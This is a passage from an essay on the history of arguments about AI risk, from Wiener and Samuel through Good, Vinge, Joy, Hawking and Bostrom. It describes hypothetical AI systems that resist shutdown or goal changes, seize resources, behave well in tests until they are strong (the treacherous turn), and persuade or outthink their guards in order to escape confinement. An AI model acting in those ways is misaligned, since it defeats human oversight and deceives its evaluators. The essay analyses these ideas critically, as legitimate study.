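In Wiener's argument, disaster happens only if the machine's purpose is wrong and people cannot step in. People who can step in can correct a wrong purpose, as the factory owner could have done in the first week, and they have no need to step in if the purpose is exactly right. Wiener says little about how anyone could become sure of a purpose beforehand, so the ability to interfere is the more practical safeguard.

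Wiener saw the greatest danger in war. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real examples, because humanity would probably be dead before there were enough of them. Its makers would have to train it on a war game instead, with rules for deciding who had won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation. Unlike the bottle factory, this case meets both conditions, because nobody can call back a nuclear strike after discovering that the scoring was wrong.

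Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and that many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their Roman masters. This comparison is the weakest part of the paper, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener gives no reason to think that a checkers program has any. It returns to something like Čapek's Robots just after Wiener had explained how machines could be dangerous without wanting to rebel.

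### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, thought that Wiener had completely misunderstood it. His reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960 under Wiener's title, with "A Refutation" added. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its central passage. Samuel writes that a machine "is not a genie", that it has neither magic nor a will of its own, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in.

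Samuel argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules he has laid down. The machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel says anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

The dispute reached the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. IBM had an interest in saying so because it sold computers, but its researcher Arthur Samuel also knew more about learning programs than almost anyone at the time.

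Samuel is right about the will, and this defeats the comparison with slaves. His program changed its weights only because he had told it to, and it was never going to work toward anything except a higher score. But the bottle factory and the monkey's paw do not depend on a will. In both, the harm comes from what somebody put in, as when the factory owner put in maximum productivity and got it. Samuel's principle is therefore consistent with Wiener's best argument, and explains why the purpose matters so much.

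Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. If a machine works out intermediate steps for itself, the programmer has specified the rule that produces them without having seen them. Samuel had not put in the weights that beat him, and could not have, or he would have played better himself. Bostrom later built much of his case on subsidiary aims of this kind.

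Samuel's dilemma, a choice between believing in magic and accepting that the human will is mechanical, persuades only readers who find the second option absurd. Turing had already said in his BBC talk that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, and the possibility had not troubled him.

Samuel did not change his mind. In March 1981, while at Stanford, he sent P. R. Masani, a professor at Pittsburgh, comments on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He wrote that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for man's failings.

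By 1981 this was a fair description of the record, since computers had done a great deal of good and had not taken over. But Samuel also explains that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far less complex than brains. Samuel reports that the gap had since narrowed greatly, and says that the new chips would have made Wiener more afraid. On the most important point, he still agreed with Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. A man who wishes for £200 without thinking about how it might arrive is a good example of such a shortcoming.

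### Good's intelligence explosion

In Wiener's examples, people give a machine the wrong purpose, but the machine does not become much cleverer. Irving John Good, a British statistician, asked what would happen if machines took over designing machines. According to the film-maker James Barrat, Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, where the two played chess and discussed thinking machines. Barrat also reports, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that IBM asked Good in 1960 to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and he treats this as a source of Good's idea. It can't have been the only source, because Muehlhauser finds a version of the argument from 1959.

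Good (1962) gave another early version in a chapter on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Evolution took an immense time to produce small animals but only about a million years to turn something like an ape into a person, so he supposed most of the difficulty lay in the early part. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. A machine at the level of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a little more than the ordinary baby. People could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

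The famous statement came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His ultraintelligent machine is much the same thing as a superintelligence. The argument, with one unstated premise filled in, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any human being at every intellectual activity.
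2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any human being can.
4. It could design a machine better than itself, that machine could design a better one still, and the improvements would not soon shrink or run out.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
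6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The fourth step is the weak premise, and Good did not state it. The definition makes the machine a better designer than we are, but this does not guarantee that it can design something better than itself. There is some reason to expect at least one such improvement, because people would already have built a machine more intelligent than themselves, and a cleverer designer ought to manage a little more. But an explosion needs a long series of improvements that do not get smaller. Each one may be harder to find than the last, and each design must be built and tested, which takes time however clever the designer is. An explosion therefore depends on whether the designers improve faster than their problems get harder. Good's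 premises do not justify his claim that it would "unquestionably" follow.

Turing had raised a related possibility more cautiously in 1950, when he compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in one above a critical size it can keep growing until it destroys the pile. He asked whether something similar could happen in a machine and left the question open.

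Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had joked that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a reply quoted by Barrat, Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but said that if people could build one, they could fairly probably reach ultraintelligence "at double the cost". The figure is a guess, though it fits his view that most of the difficulty lies below the human level.

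Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. He also expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry. That was a minority view for decades, but developers now build the leading AI systems this way.

Good's warning is his condition that the machine be docile, and Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always leave it out. Good assumes that people will have to ask the machine how to control it. This is circular, because they could trust its advice only if it were already docile, and if they were sure of that they would hardly need the advice. Good does not explain how to make a machine docile.

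Good was nevertheless hopeful in the 1960s. Barrat connects this hope with the Second World War, when computing machines had helped defeat Germany, and with the threat of nuclear war, which seemed to require better thinking than people's own. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to cause overpopulation by abolishing disease, and to design cheap robots that would put people out of work. He thought the machines would have to help solve these problems.

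Good changed his mind late in life. In 1998 he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society and wrote a short biography of himself in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his former assistant, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it, Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

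Barrat calls this a U-turn, and Good had plainly reversed his view of the value of building the machine. His view of the danger had changed less, since he had made everything depend on docility from the beginning. The biography adds the point about competition, but no technical argument. Butler had made that point about steam engines, and Čapek about armies of Robots. Competition might lead people to build the machine before they knew how to make it docile. The passage is only a few lines long, and Good wrote "suspects", so it is better evidence of how his hopes had faded than of how likely extinction is.

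### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a symposium sponsored by NASA that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By "the Singularity" he meant the point after which people could no longer predict or direct events. He quoted Good's passage with its condition included, but thought Good had avoided the worst consequence, which was that such a machine would not be our tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not believe anyone could prevent the Singularity. He argued that a government ban would only ensure that someone else got the technology first. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than the people guarding it would eventually find a way out, and any built-in rules strict enough to work would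 make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. He considered human extinction possible and not necessarily the most frightening outcome. His argument about rules is the most useful of these, because it explains why people might choose a dangerous machine even when a safer one exists. But he assumes that making a machine safer always makes it less capable, and a machine that reliably does what its owners want might well outsell one that does not.

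Bill Joy brought the warning to a much wider audience in April 2000 with an article in the magazine *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so readers could not easily write him off as an enemy of technology. A passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had disturbed him. It described people becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the reasoning hard to dismiss, and then discovered that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with bombs. Joy feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because the products of all three might copy themselves, and small groups might be able to make them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous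 lines of research, and pointed out that the United States had given up developing biological weapons. The proposal is serious, but Vinge's objection about competition applies to it, because a country loses much less by giving up a weapon it hardly expects to use than by giving up a machine its rivals are using to get rich.

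## Hawking's public statements, 2001 to 2018

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Stephen Hawking took up the subject in the press seventeen months later, and his first advice was to keep pace with the machines. He held Isaac Newton's former professorship at Cambridge and spoke through a computer because of motor neurone disease.

### The lecture of 1996 and the Focus interview

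Hawking came to the subject through biology. His lecture *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996) divided the history of life into phases. For about three and a half billion years, natural selection changed living things through their genes. For the last ten thousand years, people have handed down knowledge in speech and writing while their DNA has hardly changed. Hawking estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by about one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) a year since our ancestors were apes. New books in English added about a hundred billion bits a year, though he thought most of this was garbage.

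Hawking expected living things to redesign themselves in the next phase. People would edit their own genes even if laws forbade it, and unimproved humans would presumably die out or become unimportant. Near the end of the lecture, he suggested sending machines to other stars, because human bodies do not last long enough for the trip. Such machines could mine distant planets to build more of themselves, and might eventually replace life based on DNA. He mentioned this calmly, and the dangers that worried him in 1996 were nuclear war, engineered viruses and a runaway greenhouse effect.

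By 2001 Hawking had added computers to the list. In an interview published in early September, the German magazine *Focus* asked him whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race were more likely to succeed mankind. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, reported in The Independent that he wanted to engineer people genetically so that computers would not overtake them. Carrell mentioned wiring computers to the brain as an alternative.

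This reversed Hawking's emphasis. Amara Angelica of the website KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for his original English answer and circulated it on 14 September in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). In that answer, Hawking says genetic engineering will improve the human race, but only slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He sees "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", and urgently wants direct connections between computers and brains, so that computers add to human intelligence. Angelica thought the meaning had been lost when the answer was translated into German and back into English.

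By Hawking's figures, computers would double in power twelve times while one genetically altered child grew up, making them about 4,000 times as powerful, so he had a good reason to prefer the brain link. Ray Kurzweil, who had called the genetic route absurdly slow, said the corrected answer was closer to his own thinking. But the brain link only postpones the problem. If the electronic part of a mind keeps doubling in power and the biological part does not, the biological part will soon contribute very little, and it is hard to see why it would stay in charge.

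### The Transcendence article

Hawking co-wrote his best-argued statement, *Stephen Hawking*, with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, although the headline names only him. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a leading textbook on artificial intelligence. Tegmark and Wilczek are physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek has a Nobel Prize. The Independent published the article on 1 May 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history.

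Hawking and his co-authors wrote that everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with machines to magnify it. Their hopes included an end to war, disease and poverty. They then described the dangers, starting with the most immediate. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Somewhat later, AI might bring great wealth and great economic dislocation. Further ahead, a machine might outwit financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

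The four scientists complained that hardly anyone was preparing for this. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on. The comparison is a good rebuke to complacency but a weaker description of the problem, because nobody would have invited the aliens or could delay their arrival, whereas people are building the machines and could in principle build them differently or later.

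Hawking and his three co-authors named four non-profit institutes as the exceptions, among them the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the Centre's advisory board. The biographical notes in The Independent left this out. The complaint about neglect may still have been fair, but it came from people who were already trying to address it.

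### The BBC interview of 2 December 2014

Seven months later, Hawking was in London to show a new communication system. Intel had built it for him with SwiftKey, a British company whose software learned from his earlier writing and suggested his next word. When a BBC interviewer asked him about the technology, his reply included his most famous sentence about AI: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The BBC reported it that day in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

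The news agency AFP (2014) printed more of Hawking's answer. He first said that the primitive forms of artificial intelligence people already had were very useful. The famous sentence came next, beginning with "But I think", which people usually omit when they quote it. Hawking was speaking with the help of one of these primitive forms, and he contrasted it with a machine that could match or surpass people. Such a machine, he said, would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. Humans, with their slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete and would be superseded".

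AFP compared this to the *Terminator* films, in which machines make war on humanity, but nothing in Hawking's answer implies a war. He may have meant that machines would supersede people without attacking them, as cars superseded horses, since he had talked in 1996 of one form of life replacing another. But "the end of the human race" is a much stronger phrase than "superseded", and he didn't explain how one would lead to the other. He gave a reason for expecting machines to become far cleverer than people, but no reason for expecting clever machines to harm people.

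On the same visit he told the Financial Times, in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, that genetic improvement takes 18 years while computers double their performance every 18 months, almost as he had put it in 2001. This time he proposed settling other planets, rather than connecting brains to computers, so that a disaster on earth would not wipe out the species. Colonies would be a sensible precaution against a nuclear war or an engineered virus, but much less use against a machine that can outthink everyone, because it could presumably build spaceships and follow people there.

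### What AI researchers replied

Most of the specialists who answered Hawking in December 2014 thought he was worrying too early. The BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* reported that Ben Medlock of SwiftKey, whose company had just improved Hawking's speech software, thought it far too soon to worry about the end of humanity. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at Liverpool, advised people in *Viewpoint* not to panic, because researchers were nowhere near building the general intelligence Hawking described and had more pressing ethical problems to deal with. Her colleagues were working on ways to prove that the intelligent parts of a system could not do anything unexpected.

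These replies are mainly about timing, and Hawking had not told the BBC when he expected full artificial intelligence. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away can still accept everything he said about what it would do. Dennis's second point is a better objection, because attention and money given to a distant danger may not be available for a present one. But the work at Liverpool shows how efforts against the two dangers can overlap, since a method for proving that a machine will do nothing unexpected would be useful in a car and even more useful in a machine cleverer than its makers.

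Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversational program Cleverbot, disagreed with Hawking less than his role in the BBC's report suggests. He expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and was betting that AI would be a force for good. But he also expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades, and he said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us infinitely, ignore us and push us aside, or conceivably destroy us.

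Mark Bishop, a professor, doubted that computers could be intelligent in the full sense. According to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, he argued that machines fundamentally lack some key human abilities, including understanding and consciousness. Hawking's argument depends only on whether machines can outperform people at designing machines, so Bishop's objection would refute it only if that required understanding or consciousness.

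Murray Shanahan, a professor of artificial intelligence at Imperial College London, gave a gentler reply. The college posted a video of his beneath Hawking's warning, on a page by Royston Ingram, who introduced him as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. Ingram called the video a brief introduction to AI, so it was probably meant mainly to explain the field to people alarmed by the headlines. Shanahan did not dismiss the long-term questions. He later talked to Nancy Mendoza of Imperial about a new research centre on the future of intelligence, which had links with the college and which Hawking opened in 2016.

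At least one reply took Hawking's side. A contributor to The Conversation pointed out that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had issued a similar warning in 1967. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but he thought the dangers so serious, and the problems so difficult, that many people should work on them beforehand. He expected the change to be sudden, with perhaps a month between having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence and having a very intelligent machine. This answers the objection that it is too early to worry, because people who waited for the machine before starting work on the problems would not have time to finish.

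### Competence and the anthill

Hawking gave the missing reason on 8 October 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) collects his answers about artificial intelligence. A teacher of the subject had written that his classes always ended in what he called "The Terminator Conversation". He told his students that software has no motives or evil morality, and that the real danger is complicated code behaving unpredictably as it ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote. He asked whether Hawking disagreed.

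CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) reported Hawking's complaint that the media had misrepresented him, and quoted his correction: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a machine far cleverer than people would be very effective at whatever it was trying to do, which would be bad for anyone who wanted something different. He asked a teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. The ants would drown, even though the teacher probably didn't hate them.

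Wiener had made a similar point with his bottle factory and the monkey's paw, but Hawking's anthill adds a difference in power. Wiener's characters suffer because they asked for the wrong thing, whereas the ants asked for nothing and nobody is thinking about them. The comparison fails here because the ants did not design the engineer, while people will design the first superintelligent machines and will try to give them acceptable goals. Hawking describes what happens if they fail, but his analogy gives no reason to expect that they will.

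Hawking gave a reason why failure would be so dangerous. A biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection has shaped them to reproduce, and that nobody has shaped an AI in this way. Hawking agreed that a designed machine would not necessarily have the goals of an evolved creature and could in principle have any goal. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the claim that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both would help it succeed. People might then lose resources they need.

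Hawking's argument on Reddit was a considerable improvement on the one he gave in the BBC interview. He had told the BBC that humans could not "compete", which makes machines sound like a rival species and invites the biologist's objection. The Reddit argument doesn't depend on rivalry, because a machine whose only goal is to build dams could still harm people by flooding the valley where they live.

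Hawking wrote that researchers had no consensus on when they would reach human-level AI, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would happen in their lifetime. He wanted the field to make "beneficial intelligence" its goal. Learning how to do that might take decades, so he urged people to start at once rather than the night before someone switched on the first human-level AI.

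Another questioner asked about unemployment. Hawking wrote that if machines produce everything people need, everyone could live in luxurious leisure provided the owners share the wealth, but most people could end up miserably poor if the owners successfully lobby against sharing it. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. His answer did not involve superintelligence. Domin, the general manager in Čapek's play, also promises a life of leisure, but he does not say who would own the goods.

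### Cambridge, Lisbon and the last book

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which had £10 million to study what AI would mean for civilisation. His speech, printed in full in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, gave roughly equal space to AI's benefits and dangers. He hoped AI would help eradicate disease and poverty and undo some of the damage industry had done to nature. He feared powerful weapons, economic disruption and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". He recalled that in 2014 he and a few others had called for more research, and said he was very glad someone had been listening.

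He also said that AI might develop a will of its own, in conflict with ours. This can be compatible with what he had told the teacher on Reddit a year earlier, that malice was not the problem, because a machine that firmly pursues a goal its makers did not intend has something like a contrary will. Still, the phrase was unhelpful because it recalled the *Terminator*, and he had complained that the press made him sound as if he believed in evil machines. Maggie Boden, a pioneer of AI research who spoke at the same event, described a more ordinary danger. She said that AI's limitations become dangerous when people use it uncritically.

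Hawking spoke by video at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 6 November 2017. VOA's *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017) put attendance at about 60,000. Feedzai, a company that uses AI to detect fraud, had invited him, according to The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'*. That headline is accurate but incomplete, since he also said "I am an optimist" and that people could make AI work in harmony with them if they prepared for the dangers well in advance.

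Ingham, in *Stephen Hawking*, gives the fullest account of the speech. Hawking said that success in creating effective AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation, and that "We just don't know". People might be infinitely helped by AI, he said, ignored and sidelined by it, or conceivably destroyed by it. Carpenter had used almost exactly these words in reply to him three years earlier. Hawking asked for good management and for research that brought in economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. He also described a European Parliament proposal for rules on robots and a European agency to advise on them.

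Only a week before he spoke in Lisbon, Hawking had told the magazine *Wired* that he thought AI would eventually replace humans, according to *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty* (Detrick, 2017). That is difficult to reconcile with his more balanced statement in Lisbon. The audience there was full of people who built or sold the technology, which may partly explain the difference.

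Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* appeared that October. The extracts from the book in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) include material from several periods of his life. Among them are his anthill comparison from 2015 and his 2016 statement that AI could develop a will of its own. He called for governments to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons before it began, and asked what would happen if such weapons had an accident like the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock prices suddenly collapsed. The book also repeats his 1996 prediction of genetically improved superhumans, in some of the same sentences.

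### The argument and where it came from

Hawking never set out his whole case in one place, but the statements fit together as follows:

1. No physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
2. Machines more intelligent than people are therefore possible, and researchers may well build them.
3. A machine that is better than people at designing AI could improve itself, and then do so again, faster and faster.
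4. Biological evolution is too slow for people to keep up, so machines would leave them far behind.
5. Such a machine would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and would probably seek survival and resources whatever those goals were.
6. If its goals conflicted with ours, it would harm us, even without malice.
7. People should therefore find out how to give machines the right goals before they build one.

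In the BBC interview, Hawking gives only the third and fourth steps before warning of the end of the human race. He omits the fifth and sixth, which explain why anyone would get hurt.

The first step in Hawking's argument, that machines could be more intelligent than humans, is the safest and the one he was best qualified to judge. Human brains are physical objects, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the best possible arrangement of matter. He put it less well in 2016, when he said that there is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and that computers can therefore equal human intelligence and exceed it. The premise supports only the claim that they can equal it. His 2014 wording avoids this mistake by referring directly to arrangements better than the brain. Even so, it shows only that such a machine is possible, not how hard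 it would be to build.

The third step is Good's intelligence explosion. The 2014 article credits the idea to him and the word "singularity" to Vinge. This step still depends on Good's assumption that the improvements would not soon run out. The fifth step is Omohundro's, and the sixth is close to Wiener's view. The seventh calls for early research, which Solomonoff had already asked for.

The fourth step is the most characteristic of Hawking, but it is weaker than it looks. He measured machines against human DNA, yet he had said in 1996 that people stopped relying on changes in their DNA ten thousand years ago. They now improve very quickly by accumulating knowledge. In 2001 the doubling of computer power was itself an example, since human engineers had produced every doubling. Hawking's lecture contains a reply that he never used in his interviews. Human brains do not grow along with the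 knowledge they have to absorb. A person who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library, whereas a machine could read all of it.

Hawking's remedy changed more than his diagnosis. In 2001 he thought the danger was a difference in speed, so he wanted to make people faster. From 2014 he asked for research, and in January 2015 he signed an open letter asking specifically for research into making AI beneficial. He was working with Russell and Tegmark at the time, and they probably influenced the change. The change also follows from the argument, because people with computers wired to their brains may still lose to a machine with the wrong goals, and nobody needs to keep up with one that has the right goals. Hawking did not claim to know how to give a machine such goals.

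## Bostrom's argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default

Nick Bostrom published most of his main ideas before Hawking made his best-known statements. In 2003, eleven years before Hawking's BBC interview, Bostrom described a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories. His book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, a few months before the interview. While Hawking asked for research into giving machines the right goals, Bostrom explained why a very intelligent machine might easily end up with the wrong ones and why its makers might not find out in time.

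### From a forecast to a warning

Bostrom began with a forecast, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He estimated the brain's computing power at about 100,000 trillion operations a second, based on the number of its neurons, their connections and the signals they send. The roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the retina, had reached a figure a thousand times lower. Bostrom expected supercomputers to match Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and his own between 2015 and 2024. An IBM machine passed Moravec's figure by 2005 without coming anywhere near human intelligence, so hardware alone was not enough. In 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

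Bostrom expected superintelligence to arrive soon after human-level machines, partly for Good's reason and partly because one machine can copy a skill that another has learned. He said little about danger. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would be obedient, or at least harmless, but he thought people would probably build them even without a guarantee.

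Four years later, he called such dangers existential risks. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion.

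The paperclip example appeared in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which treated the choice of the machine's top goal as the central problem. Bostrom took several of the paper's ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who wanted to build what he called "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky had also played the part of a machine locked in a computer and, using only typed messages, talked people into letting him out. Bostrom cited this as preliminary evidence that a confined superintelligence might persuade its guards to release it. The evidence is weak because the guards were volunteers in a game, although a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than a human playing one.

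The other main part of Bostrom's argument came from Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless their designers counteract them. He said such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage and acquire resources.

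Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with pioneering this idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, though filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. The paper turned the idea into a general thesis and paired it with a second thesis about goals. *Superintelligence* then presented the whole argument at book length. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any earlier work on the subject.

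### The argument in outline

Bostrom spread his case over several chapters of the book. It comes to this:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival and resources (instrumental convergence).
3. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to shape the future as it chose and to stop anyone from interfering.
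4. Nobody knows how to state human values precisely enough to build them into a machine, and goals that leave them out are easier to build in.
5. A machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe (the treacherous turn).
6. Unless people solve these problems beforehand, the first superintelligence will therefore probably have a goal that conflicts with human survival, and the power to pursue it.

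"By default" means that disaster will happen if nobody does anything special to prevent it. Bostrom spent much of the book on ways to avoid disaster, and he did not say it was inevitable.

### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He compares the two to the axes of a graph on which every point represents a possible agent, so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon make itself so.

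Bostrom argues that people find this hard to believe because they have met only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. Such an insect, if it had evolved, would presumably still care about food and injury, but an artificial mind need not care about either.

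### Why different goals lead to the same means

Bostrom argues that a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible would have reason to seek five things.

A superintelligence whose goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would try to survive, even without a fear of death, because it could calculate more decimals if it kept running. If an exact copy could carry on the work, the original might not resist being deleted.

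A machine built to calculate the decimals of pi would try to keep that goal. Because it would judge any change by its current goal, it would resist being made to calculate square roots instead, since it would then produce fewer decimals of pi. Bostrom considers this motive even more basic than survival for software, which can move between bodies. He admits exceptions, such as a machine that openly changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

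An AI working on a mathematical problem would try to become more intelligent, since a better mathematician might find a faster method. But the value of greater intelligence depends on the situation. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

A superintelligence whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would look for better technology, meaning anything that turns its resources into more decimals. What counts as better depends on whose goals are at stake. Mechanical looms were more efficient, but handloom weavers opposed them with good reason, because the looms made their skills worthless.

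Finally, it would acquire resources. It could turn matter into computers and use energy to run them, so it would be hard to have too much of either. Bostrom expects getting more to become much easier once the machine can build spacecraft that copy themselves. Even a machine whose goals concerned only one planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it.

These derivations are convincing as far as they go, and most of them apply to people too. Someone who wants to found an orchestra and someone who wants to cure malaria both need money, health and time. The worry is that the machine's pursuit of resources has no natural limit. People get tired of making money or want to do something else with their lives, but the machine has no other goals that would lead it to stop.

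### The paperclip machine

In Bostrom's best-known example, programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It starts turning the earth, and then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It would have reason to get rid of people, even without any malice toward them, because they are made of useful material, they occupy a planet it could use, and they might try to switch it off. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

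*Paperclip maximizer*, on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, explains that the example uses paperclips because the goal is so unlikely and so free of emotion. Readers could disagree about whether a machine's goal of winning a war was worth human lives, but not about whether making paperclips was.

Asking for exactly one million paperclips would limit the number of paperclips, but not the resources a machine could use to become more certain that it had succeeded. Bostrom considers this case in *Superintelligence*, and in 2012 he had already discussed a machine whose goal was to make only 32. Suppose the machine scores one point if it has made exactly a million paperclips that meet the specification, and nothing otherwise. It makes them and calculates a 99.99% chance that it has succeeded. If it stops there, its expected score is 0.9999. Counting them again might raise that to 0.99999.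 The gain is tiny, but the score is the machine's only goal, so counting again is the better choice. It would then have reason to build better instruments to check the count, and more computers to check the instruments.

Programmers could instead tell the machine to stop once it is 95% certain that it has made a million paperclips. Bostrom answers that the machine could then choose a modest plan but would not have to, since turning the whole earth into factories would also make it 95% certain. Programmers could also penalize the machine for whatever it uses. This would end the pointless counting, but they would have to set the right penalty for everything the machine might damage, including people. To do that, they would need to know how to state human values, which was the original difficulty.

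The example assumes that the machine calculates expected scores and always chooses the highest. A simple program stops when its counter reaches a million, without calculating the chance that the counter is wrong. Bostrom shows that a limited goal does not guarantee limited behaviour, but he does not show that every machine with a limited goal would act without limits.

### The first superintelligence and its power

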